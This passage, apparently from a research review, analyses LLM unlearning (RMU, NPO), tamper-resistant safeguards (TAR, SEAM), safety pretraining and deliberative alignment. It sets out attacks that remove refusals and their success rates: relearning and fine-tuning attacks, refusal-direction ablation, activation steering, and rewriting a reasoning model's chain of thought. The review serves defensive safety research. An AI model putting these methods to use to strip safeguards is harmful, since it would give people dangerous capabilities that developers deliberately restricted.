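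Suppose two hazardous passages have activations (3, 4) and (5, 0), and the target c·u is (16, 12). If training succeeds, both activations become (16, 12). They then no longer contain the information that later layers need to distinguish the passages and retrieve the right facts about each. Representation rerouting, the loss behind circuit breakers, imposes a weaker constraint because it only pushes activations away from their original direction and sets no common target.

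Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, analyzed how this affects the output. They assumed that the activations for every token of hazardous text match the target except for a small random error. The scores for the next word then depend on that error rather than the question, so the model has little confidence in any answer and produces nonsense or mistakes. They also found that RMU works poorly in middle and late layers, where activations can already be longer than c. Their variant sets c according to the length of the activations and works at most layers.

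The table shows accuracy before and after RMU. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Biosecurity questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 8.30 → 8.17 |

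RMU lowered Zephyr's overall MMLU score only slightly, but the losses were larger in subjects neighbouring the unlearned material. It preserved the model's knowledge of college biology and computer science but removed much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. Li and colleagues chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

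### Erased, suppressed or damaged

A score near 25% shows that the model no longer gives the right answers, but not why. There are at least three possible reasons, and more than one can apply to the same model.

| What happened to the model | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Training erased the knowledge | The model relearns the material no faster than one that never saw it |
| Training suppressed the knowledge | The answer is still readable from the activations, or comes back unusually fast |
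| Training damaged the model in general | Unrelated knowledge and ordinary text suffer too |

General damage is the easiest problem to detect. Li and colleagues also tried an older unlearning method, LLMU, on Zephyr. It severely damaged the model, cutting conversation quality from 7.33 to 1.00, but removed little of the targeted knowledge, as the biosecurity score only fell from 63.7% to 59.5%.

Erasure is harder to distinguish from suppression. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from the model's activations. After RMU, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer, which the researchers took as evidence that RMU doesn't merely hide the information. But a probe can detect only what the model has already retrieved. RMU scrambles the activations on hazardous text at one layer and leaves the weights of all later layers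 unchanged, so any facts stored in those weights could remain and be retrieved if the layers received a usable input. RMU also leaves the layers before the edited ones unchanged, so a probe's failure there isn't evidence of unlearning.

Li and colleagues also ran an automated text attack on Yi-34B with two questions. The attack extracted answers from the original model within 50 steps but still failed on the unlearned model after 2,500. This isn't strong evidence of erasure either. Dang and colleagues argue that RMU makes it hard to find text changes that would help such an attack, so the search can fail even if the knowledge survives. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it edits only three layers.

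### Testing the tests

In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) checked these measurements on models whose knowledge was known in advance. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each a birth city from a list of 12. Two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, learned the cities of 108 people, and Kaleem then tried to make each model forget 48 of those cities. The remaining 48 of the 156 people, whose cities neither model learned, served as controls.

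For comparison, Kaleem trained a version of each model on data that left out the 48 people to be forgotten. Kaleem also built versions that were certain to retain the facts, by freezing the lower layers and unlearning only in the layers above. Activations in the frozen layers stayed identical to those of the model before unlearning, however thoroughly the facts seemed to be gone from the output.

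Kaleem compared models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person gets a higher score from the model under test than another randomly chosen person gets from the never-taught model. A value of 0.5 means the measurement doesn't distinguish the two models. For the suppressed models, ordinary and rephrased questions gave values of 0.51 to 0.58, so anyone testing only the answers would have concluded that the models had unlearned the information. Probes, relearning and a method that reads predictions from intermediate layers all separated the models better, with values from 0.65 to 1.00.

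Kaleem then applied the same measurements to RMU and to negative preference optimisation (NPO), which uses a loss adapted from preference training to lower the probability of the answers to be forgotten. The AUROC values in the table are for Qwen3 only, but the ranges for answer probability and for relearning in the suppressed models also include GPT-2.

| Measurement | Suppressed models | NPO | RMU |
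|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the forgotten answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The probe indicated that RMU had removed the facts completely, but the relearning test indicated that they were still there. In that test, Kaleem retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birth city gives no clue to another's, so a model that had lost the facts should have improved on the other half no more than a model that was never taught them. The RMU model improved much more. Kaleem suggests that its weights may still be close to those of the model that had learned the facts, even though the facts no longer show up in its activations.

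The evidence on NPO is weaker. With only 48 people, chance could produce values not far from 0.58 to 0.61, though all three training runs fell in that range. NPO also did more general damage, lowering the probability of the correct city even for the control people, by 10 to 15 nats on Qwen3 (each nat is a factor of about 2.7). RMU had almost no effect on the controls.

Every unlearned model gave the forgotten answer a much lower probability than the never-taught model did. Even under RMU, which had the smallest gap, the probability was more than 2,000 times lower. This gap is a useful warning sign that a model may still store the answer, because a model that had never learned a person's birth city should not give it an unusually low probability. Measuring the gap also requires no access to activations. However, a model that had only learned to avoid city names when asked about these people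 might show the same gap without storing which city was right.

Researchers sometimes judge a change to a model by how far it moves activations. Kaleem tested this measure on LEACE, a technique that provably removes all information a linear probe could use. In GPT-2, LEACE moved activations for the forgotten people only 1.08 to 1.40 times as far as those for the controls, below the threshold of 1.5 that Kaleem had used in an earlier version of the study. How far activations move is therefore a poor guide to what information they still carry, which matters for earlier comparisons of training methods.

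Kaleem used artificial facts with single-token answers, so knowledge spread over many related facts may behave differently. The models are also tiny by current standards. RMU only just met the criteria for successful unlearning on Qwen3, and it did not make GPT-2 forget at all.

### Knowledge that comes back

Studies of real knowledge support the same conclusion. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) tried to recover hazardous knowledge from unlearned models, mostly with methods that leave the weights unchanged. These methods can't teach the model anything permanent, so whatever they recover must have survived unlearning. According to Kaleem, the study found that unlearning is often no more robust than ordinary safety fine-tuning. Kaleem also describes work by Deeb and Roger, who retrained models on some of the unlearned facts and recovered others that were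 not in the new training data.

Tests that use fine-tuning to recover unlearned knowledge need a control, because fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. A model that answers biosecurity questions after training on biosecurity papers may have learned the answers from those papers. If it answers them after training on unrelated text, or much sooner than a model that never saw the topic, it probably had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

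*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers a reason why RMU is easy to undo. The gradient of RMU's loss has large components along the main directions in which activations vary, and the paper argues that later training easily reverses changes along those directions. Its alternative confines unlearning to the minor directions. If this account is right, how much a model forgets and how easily that forgetting is reversed depend on different things, so a developer who tunes a method only for low test scores may get a change that doesn't last.

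### Safeguards built to survive further training

TAR and SEAM address fine-tuning directly. TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, starts from a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning. It then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and tries to make them fail:

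TAR loss = λ₁ · average safety loss after a simulated attack + λ₂ · loss on ordinary text

Calculating exactly how each weight affects the outcome of a whole attack would take a great deal of compute, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. It computes the gradient at the shifted weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of safety loss mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to make the attacker's own training loss as large as possible, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell, so the attacker only had to keep training. For hazardous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, and this uncertainty eventually lasted throughout the simulated attack. For refusals, they used the DPO loss. They tested the resulting models against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks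 and reported resistance to hundreds of steps.

SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Write g₁ for the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g₂ for the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. The objective is

SEAM loss = unlearning loss + α · refusal loss + β · cosine of g₁ and g₂

The unlearning loss makes harmful answers less probable, and the refusal loss trains the model to decline harmful requests. The last term pushes g₁, the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, and g₂, the gradient of the loss on harmless answers, in opposite directions. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers moves the weights by −η·g₁, where η is the step size, and this changes the loss on harmless answers by about −η(g₁ · g₂). For example, if g₁ is (3, 0), g₂ is (−2, 1) and η is 0.01, the dot product is −6 and the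 harmless loss rises by about 0.06. Over many steps, the model loses its general ability along with its safeguards. The unlearning loss makes this more likely because it increases the number of steps an attack needs.

Neither TAR nor SEAM requires removing harmful knowledge from the model. TAR simulates only fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM's trap works only if an attacker follows the harmful gradient. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested refusal-trained versions and concluded that both safeguards remain vulnerable to simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning, because the harmful knowledge from pretraining is still in the model.

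This conclusion may not extend to the version of TAR that restricts hazardous knowledge, which starts from an unlearned model. SEAM and TAR are also harder to compare because they reduced the model's general ability by different amounts. Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.0% on MMLU originally, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Some of TAR's apparent protection may therefore come from this loss of ability, although Kuo and colleagues trained these versions themselves, and other settings might have done less harm.

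### Never learning the material

A model that never saw the material has no hidden knowledge of it to recover, so Kaleem used one as the standard for successful erasure. But with filtering, developers have to decide what to leave out before pretraining, and fixing a mistake means training the model again. Filtering also can't stop someone from teaching the material to the finished model, as Li and colleagues point out, though that person has to teach it from scratch.

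Some developers filter for a broader purpose, which is to change how a model behaves as well as what it knows. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scores web text for harmfulness and combines several changes to the data:

- It keeps text that the classifiers score as safe.
- It rewrites unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones.
- It turns the most harmful material into requests followed by refusals.
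- It labels text with metatags that mark how harmful it is.

The project released models trained with different combinations of these changes. After the models were fine-tuned on school mathematics, which can accidentally weaken safeguards, attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time on the model trained on raw data and 33.6% on the one trained with rewritten passages. Adding refusals lowered the rate further, and adding lessons in moral reasoning produced the largest drop. The paper concludes that removing risky text doesn't by itself make a model robust.

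*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) explains that later fine-tuning easily weakens refusals learned only at the end of training. The study therefore varies when refusals are introduced into the training data. Ablation is a different test because it involves no further training.

### Safety pretraining under ablation

In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) ran that test on six of the released models, all versions of SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, and on four ordinary chat models: the standard SmolLM2, GLM-4-9B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B. They gave 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts to the original and ablated versions of each model, 20 systems in total.

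GPT-5 judged whether each of the 2,000 replies was a refusal. Two people had first labelled 200 of the replies and agreed on 195. GPT-5's judgements matched their labels more closely than any other judge's did, with a correlation of about 0.98.

| Pretraining data | Refusal of harmful prompts under ablation |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe text and rewritten passages | Highest of all before ablation, then fell for many prompts |
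| The same, with refusals | Fell less |
| The same, with metatags but no refusals | Changed little |
| Everything combined | Changed least |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach, and that combined interventions spread safety information over more of the model. Their results support the second claim better than the first, because none of the six models learned from refusals alone. Refusals were only added to filtered and rewritten data, where they made the model harder to attack. The standard SmolLM2 is closest to refusal-only training. It had no safety pretraining and lost much of its refusal, but it also differs from the other models in other ways.

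Judging by the names of the released files, the model with everything combined also went through a later version of the instruction tuning than the other five, which could account for part of its advantage.

A more serious problem is that the researchers did not ablate the difference in means. According to their description, they centred the harmful and harmless activations separately, pooled them, and took the direction along which the pooled activations varied most. Centring each group separately removes the difference between their means. Suppose the harmful activations are (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the harmless ones are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The difference in means is (3, 0). After centring, both groups consist of (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the pooled activations vary most along (0, 1), and ablating that direction leaves the whole difference in place.

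The ablation did reduce refusal in several models, so the chosen direction clearly had some connection with refusal. But it had no effect on Qwen3-14B, whereas Muhamed and colleagues' ablation attack nearly always succeeded on the smaller Qwen3-8B. A model that kept refusing in this study may therefore have done so only because the attack missed its refusal direction. Repeating the test with a difference-in-means direction from each checkpoint would be easy, since all the models are public.

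The study also counted refusals without checking what the models wrote when they complied, so it tested the refusal mechanism but not whether filtering had removed anything dangerous. The model trained only on safe text lost refusals under ablation, but its answers may have contained little of use to an attacker. Researchers could test this by ablating models trained on filtered and unfiltered data and comparing how accurately they answer questions on the filtered topics. This would require models with more than 1.7 billion parameters, because models of that size may know too little about specialised subjects for filtering to make a visible difference. The larger models in the study did not use this pretraining recipe, so whether its benefits hold in larger models is unknown from these results.

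## Deliberative alignment and refusal during reasoning

An ordinary chat model begins its answer straight after the prompt, so its processing of the prompt largely determines whether it refuses. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought. Deliberative alignment trains the model to recall written safety rules in this text and work out how they apply. If refusal depends on that reasoning, a single direction estimated at the end of the prompt may no longer capture it.

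### How the training works

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which the company used for o1 and its other o-series reasoning models. Training starts from a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has seen no safety data. To make safety examples, the researchers put the rules relevant to a request in the system prompt and have a reasoning model write out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model that also has the rules filters the results. The researchers then delete the rules from the prompts and fine-tune on what remains:

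loss = −log P(reasoning and answer | request), on examples drawn from P(reasoning and answer | request, rules)

The model being trained never gets the rules in its input, so it has to learn their content to predict reasoning that cites them. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes its own reasoning and answers, and the judge, which still has the rules, provides a reward. People write the rules but don't have to write or label example answers.

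In the 2022 version of constitutional AI, the written principles only shape the training data, so the chat model never needs to recall them when it answers. Anthropic's newer training teaches the model the text of its constitution, which brings the company's method closer to OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, an earlier chat model, while refusing fewer harmless requests. Outsiders can't inspect o1's activations, but OpenAI also used deliberative alignment for GPT-OSS-20B, whose weights are public. Most of the evidence about the method's internal effects therefore comes from that one model.

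### Where the decision could form

A reasoning model's decision to refuse could form at the end of the prompt, during the chain of thought, or when the model switches from reasoning to answering. Deliberative alignment probably spreads the decision over the chain of thought, because the model has to recall a rule and apply it to reach that decision. An attack that targets only the end of the prompt would then miss part of the mechanism.

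The reasoning might also just justify an outcome the model had already reached. The model could cite a rule and then refuse in either case, so reading the text can't show whether the reasoning caused the refusal.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested this on four open models. Two are Llama and Qwen models that learned by imitating about 800,000 outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The third, Qwen3-8B, learned from a larger Qwen3 model. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, is the only one with documented training in deliberative alignment.

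### Fixing the reasoning and resampling the answer

The main dataset has 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts. For each prompt, the researchers sampled five chains of thought, and then five answers from each. For this experiment they added 500 borderline prompts, because GPT-OSS refused so much of the original set that its outcomes hardly varied. A judge that did not see the reasoning scored each final answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific, convincing compliance.

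The comparison uses two standard deviations: one across all 25 answers to a prompt, and one across the five answers to a single trace. If every answer to some traces scores 0 and every answer to the others scores 1, the trace completely determines the outcome, and the standard deviation can reach 0.5 for the prompt but is zero within each trace.

| Model | Mean score | Standard deviation, prompt fixed | Standard deviation, prompt and trace fixed | Fall |
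|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

Part of each fall in standard deviation comes from using smaller groups. If 10% of answers complied and the trace made no difference, most groups of five answers would contain no compliant answer, and the average standard deviation would be about a third lower than for groups of 25. The figure for Qwen3-8B is therefore weak evidence that its reasoning matters.

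Individual prompts give much stronger evidence. Yamaguchi and colleagues found prompts where the outcome varied widely between traces but hardly at all within one, including at least 32 for each model they examined further. If traces made no difference, the chance that 10 compliant answers out of 25 would all fall under just two traces would be about three in a million. The model's activations at the end of the prompt are the same whichever trace follows, so the sampled text must have caused the difference.

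GPT-OSS's answer is nearly certain once its reasoning trace is fixed. But its outcomes varied little between traces, so the reasoning changes the result on only a small share of prompts.

### First sentence or gradual build-up

To find when the outcome settles, the researchers took 32 of these variable prompts for each of two models, GPT-OSS and the distilled Llama. They cut each reasoning trace after the first sentence, then after the second, and so on. The model then generated the rest of its reasoning and an answer ten times from each cut.

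In the distilled Llama, the spread of outcomes dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after one sentence, but in GPT-OSS it narrowed gradually throughout, which is consistent with the prediction for deliberative alignment.

Small differences in the distilled model's first sentences can strongly affect whether it refuses. In the published examples, openings that described someone else making the request nearly always led to refusal, while those that treated the request as the writer's own task usually led to compliance, though the average scores for the latter ranged from 0.18 to 0.99. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the distilled Qwen. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1, but they did not test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

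### How much the model has settled before it reasons

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that they could often predict whether a model's final answer would be a refusal by applying a linear probe to the last-layer activation at the first token of the chain of thought. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning on 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts.

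For GPT-OSS, the probe's AUROC was 0.939, compared with 0.601 from knowing only which word came first. Probes at earlier positions were weak over most of the prompt and improved sharply near its end. Information about the coming refusal is therefore concentrated in about the same place as in a chat model.

This fits better with Yamaguchi and colleagues' results than it first appears. Suppose a model refuses one prompt in 90% of its traces and another in 10%. A probe that only tells the two prompts apart has an AUROC of 0.9, yet the trace can still change the outcome on either prompt. Ri and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt for the probe, so the probe mostly measures differences between prompts. The model's state at the end of the prompt seems to set the probability of refusal, and the reasoning seems to determine the outcome when that probability is not close to 0 or 1.

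A second experiment is harder to square with a gradual decision. Ri and colleagues cut traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight answers from each cut. With q as the share of refusals among the eight, they measured

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

Even at the 20% cut, the average was below 0.2 in all four models, whereas coin flips would give 0.875. It fell further at later cuts. They conclude that later reasoning mostly continues in a direction set early on.

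The measure can't show this alone, because it would be zero at both cuts even if all eight answers refused at 20% and all eight complied at 100%. A check on individual sentences supports the conclusion more directly. Other language models marked where the reasoning switched between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance. About 74% of these switches came when at least 95% of sampled answers already fell on one side, so much of the apparent weighing-up had little chance of changing the outcome.

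Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts for GPT-OSS because the reasoning trace mattered on them, whereas Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of prompts. Both results would be compatible with models deciding gradually on a minority of difficult requests.

Reasoning also did not make the models better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. Ri and colleagues compared each model's usual answer with reasoning switched on and off, and the outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. When the outcome changed, GPT-OSS mostly moved towards refusal, on both harmful and harmless prompts. The other three models mostly moved towards compliance.

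### Two accounts of how distilled models lose refusal

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer many harmful requests that related chat models refuse. *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the start of the reasoning. The researchers took refusal vectors from ordinary chat models and used them to steer distilled models of the same families. On the distilled Llama, steering away from refusal raised attack success from 45% to 75%, and steering toward refusal lowered it to 21%, so the distilled model had kept a usable version of the chat model's refusal mechanism.

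While the distilled models processed a harmful prompt, their activations along these vectors stayed fairly close to those of the chat models, but they dropped sharply at the first generated token. The drop is partly expected, because a chat model is about to write an apology at that point, while the distilled models almost always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse.

Changing that first position still had a large effect. Forcing the reasoning to start with the single word "Safety" lowered attack success on another test from 37.4% to 4.5% in the distilled Llama, and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the distilled Qwen. A trained vector in the same position lowered the Llama rate to 2.2%, but the rate was 41.9% when a vector trained the same way was placed at the front of the prompt. These results fit the first-sentence effect well. Protection against jailbreak prompts was weaker,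 with one attack still succeeding 25.3% of the time.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, found the loss at the end of the reasoning rather than the start. They trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token. In poorly protected reasoning models, including both of these distilled models, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning, levelled off, then fell abruptly at the closing markers just before the answer. Qwen3's reasoning version and Phi-4-Reasoning showed little or no fall. Disabling about 3% of attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, brought attack success below 10%.

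The high scores during reasoning may not mean that the model was about to refuse. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refused harmful requests and answered ordinary ones, so it could have learned to detect harmful content, which Zhao and colleagues distinguish from refusal. If so, the scores fall at the end because the model stops dealing with the topic and prepares to answer. The head experiment is better evidence because it changed the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show what the probe was detecting earlier on.

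The two accounts may also describe one process. Both patterns would appear if the score started low, rose as the reasoning discussed the harm, and dropped when the answer began.

### Ablating the refusal direction

Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested whether removing one direction disables refusal in their four models. To find the direction, they compared activations on prompts that a model consistently refused with activations on prompts it consistently answered, all from the harmful and borderline set. They computed two versions, one from the tokens at the end of the prompt and one from an average over the whole chain of thought. They then removed the direction at every layer and token while the model generated new reasoning.

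The table shows refusal rates on 487 held-out prompts. A prompt counts as refused if its average score was below 0.4. The last two columns show average compliance scores on 24 prompts that all four models had refused.

| Model | Refusal before | After, reasoning direction | After, prompt direction | Score on 24 prompts, reasoning direction | Score on 24 prompts, prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
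| Distilled Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The paper describes ablation as less reliable in reasoning models than in chat models without reasoning. The scores on the 24 prompts support this, since Qwen3 and GPT-OSS averaged about 0.6 even with the better direction. The refusal rates are weaker evidence, because chat models also keep a few per cent of their refusals after ablation. The researchers did not test a chat model the same way, so the comparison relies on earlier results with other prompts and judges.

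As a side effect, ablation with the reasoning direction typically lowered scores on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a set of hard reasoning puzzles by 5% to 30% of their original value, although two of the twelve scores did not fall. Arditi and colleagues found average losses below one percentage point in chat models, but they used easier tests. A small disturbance may also do more damage when it acts on every token of a long chain of reasoning.

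GPT-OSS broke down more often than the other models. With the prompt direction removed, 39.9% of its outputs on the 24 prompts never finished, compared with 2.4% before. The researchers scored these as zero, so the outputs that did finish must have averaged about 0.9. Removing the prompt direction was thus very effective when the model finished its output. This is surprising if GPT-OSS's decision whether to refuse is spread over its reasoning, though less so because the ablation also covered the reasoning tokens.

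*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* reports a different result for the same model. A direction taken from the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent compliance, and one taken from the last token of the reasoning turned none. The two studies built their directions from different prompts, and the later one discarded incoherent output, but neither difference clearly explains the size of the gap. As with LAT, the stronger attack is more informative, so GPT-OSS probably has a direction whose removal disables most refusals but also damages the model somewhat.

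The directions from the prompt and from the reasoning had low cosine similarity in all four models. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that several directions contribute to refusal. But averages over such different kinds of text would differ anyway, so ablating both directions together would be a better test.

### Steering with the reasoning fixed, removed or rewritten

In the ablation experiment, the model's activations and its reasoning changed at the same time. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated these changes in the distilled Llama. They steered the model on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused, subtracting a multiple of its own refusal direction from its activations at one layer and every token.

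| Reasoning the model answered from | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Its original reasoning | None | 0% |
| Its original reasoning | Direction from the end of the prompt | 39% |
| Its original reasoning | Direction from the end of the reasoning | 43% |
| No reasoning | Direction from the end of the prompt | 70% |
| Reasoning rewritten under steering | Direction from the end of the prompt | 94% |
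| Reasoning rewritten under steering | None | 48% |

Testing only with the original reasoning in place would have made the model seem fairly resistant to steering. But an attacker with access to the activations can discard that reasoning and steer the model while it writes new reasoning.

The rise from 39% to 70% suggests that the original reasoning was sustaining refusal. However, the paper gives no result for removing the reasoning without steering, which might have eliminated some refusals by itself. The judge also agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 answers. Errors of that size could easily account for the difference between 39% and 43%, but not for the difference between 39% and 94%.

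### Why reasoning can restore refusal or carry its reversal

A chain of thought is stored as words, outside the activations that an intervention changes, and the model attends to those words again as it generates each token of its answer. If they include a conclusion that the request is harmful and should be refused, later layers can still produce a refusal from them after steering has weakened the original signal. This is possible because steering shifts activations along one direction, while the meaning of the written reasoning is represented along many others.

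Written reasoning can preserve a decision to comply in the same way. Steering during the reasoning changes which words the model writes. Those words stay in the context and keep making compliance more likely after the steering stops, which is why the rewritten reasoning alone reversed 48% of refusals.

Neither the model's activations nor its reasoning fully controls whether it refuses. If steering and rewritten reasoning each worked on an independent random share of prompts, together they would reverse the outcome on 1 − 0.61 × 0.52, or 68%, of prompts. They actually reversed 94%, so many prompts needed both. This could happen if the model refuses whenever the support for refusal from its activations and its reasoning adds up to more than zero. For example, if each contributes 2, steering that lowers the activations' contribution to −1 leaves a total of 1, and the model still refuses. Replacing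 the reasoning with text that contributes −1 also leaves 1. Making both changes gives −2, and the model complies. Steering without any reasoning gives −1, so the model also complies.

This also helps explain an apparent conflict with Yin and colleagues, who found that cutting the reasoning short made the same distilled models refuse more. Yang and colleagues selected requests that the model refused, so its reasoning on them supported refusal. Over a wider set of harmful requests, a poorly protected model's reasoning often leads it to comply, and stopping the reasoning early can make it refuse more.

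GPT-OSS appears to depend on its written reasoning too. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* gave the model reasoning for why a harmless request was harmful, and it refused in all seven cases. When given reasoning for why a harmful request was harmless, it complied with six of ten requests, and with five of the ten in a repeat. The samples are small, but the results are consistent with the model's answers showing almost no variation once a trace is fixed.

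### What deliberative alignment can take credit for

The best evidence for the prediction is that the decision comes early in the distilled Llama and gradually in GPT-OSS, but this comparison covers only two models. They differ in size, with 20 billion parameters in GPT-OSS and 8 billion in the Llama, and come from different pretraining runs. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on safety rules and with reinforcement learning, while the Llama was trained only to imitate another model's outputs, with no documented safety training at that stage. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of training from that of size, and suggest that imitation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function.

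A controlled test would train copies of one reasoning model on the same safety prompts and final answers. The first copy would learn reasoning that cites the safety rules, the second would learn equally long reasoning that never mentions them, and the third would learn only the answers. A fourth would start as a duplicate of the trained first copy and then go through reinforcement learning with the judge. Resampling the reasoning sentence by sentence would show whether citing the rules makes the decision whether to refuse more gradual. Ablating the refusal direction extracted from each copy, both with the reasoning fixed and with it rewritten, would show whether a gradual decision is harder to remove.

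## Weight edits that hide the refusal direction

If a model keeps refusing after ablation, its refusal may work differently from an ordinary chat model's, or the attack may have removed the wrong direction. Two defences from 2026 are control cases for the second possibility. Both edit the weights of a finished chat model without retraining it on safety data. They aim to make the refusal direction hard to estimate without changing refusal itself.

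### Refusal aliases

Truong edits the matrices that write the outputs of attention and the MLPs into the residual stream. Let y be the vector that such a matrix would normally add, r̂ a refusal direction of length one, and a a random vector. With one refusal direction, the edited matrix adds

y′ = y − (r̂ · y) r̂ + (r̂ · y) a

The second term removes the refusal signal, and the third adds it back along its alias, a. If y is (3, 1, 0), r̂ is (1, 0, 0) and a is (0, 0, 1), then y′ is (0, 1, 3). A later matrix that responded to the first coordinate would no longer respond to the signal. Truong therefore also corrects the matrices that read from the stream, so that their outputs stay as close as possible to the originals. In the example, the corrected matrix would respond to the third coordinate. The model still computes refusal in much the same way, but from a signal in a different direction.

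A single alias would give little protection, because an attacker could find it by recomputing the difference in means. But Truong edits every layer from layer 9 onwards and seems to draw a new alias for each matrix, so the signal changes direction as it builds up. Suppose 16 matrices each add a signal of length 1 along perpendicular aliases, and an attacker estimates the direction after all 16. After the first four, the signal has a cosine of 0.5 with that estimate. Ablating the estimated direction at that point leaves 75% of the signal's squared length for the next layers to read. A separate estimate for each layer would avoid this mismatch, but Truong tested only the standard attack, with a single direction re-estimated after the edit.

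It is also unclear which directions the aliases replace. Truong centred the harmful and harmless outputs on their means, subtracted one set from the other, and kept the main axes of variation. If each set was centred on its own mean, the centring removed the difference in means, as it did in Agnihotri and colleagues' ablation study. The edit could then have replaced directions other than the one the attack targets.

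### What the refusal score measures

Truong reports that the aliases raised the refusal score after ablation by 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 on Gemma-2-9B, but does not define the score. It can't be a refusal rate, because some values are negative. It is probably the measure that *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* uses to compare candidate directions:

score = log(P ÷ (1 − P))

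Here P is the probability that the reply starts with a token that typically opens a refusal. The last column of the table shows the scores converted under that assumption.

| Model | Score before ablation | Score after ablation | Implied P after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.03 | 5.69 | 99.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, aliases | 10.24 | 7.85 | 99.96% |
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 7.12 | −16.01 | 0.00001% |
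| Gemma-2-9B, aliases | 7.20 | −1.31 | 21% |

If this reading is right, the gain on Llama-3 means very little, because the attack must have failed on the original model, which still opened nearly every reply with a refusal after ablation. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ablation lowered the same model's score to −9.7, corresponding to a P of about 0.006%. Truong's Llama-3 comparison with circuit breakers has the same weakness.

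The gain on Gemma-2 was partial. The model typically went from almost never opening a reply with a refusal to doing so about a fifth of the time. Truong also reports that a judge found harmful answers to only 1% or 2% of requests, with or without the aliases. These figures almost certainly describe the models before ablation, since Muhamed and colleagues found that ablation usually succeeded on the original Gemma-2-9B. So we don't know how often the edited model gives harmful answers once its refusal direction is ablated.

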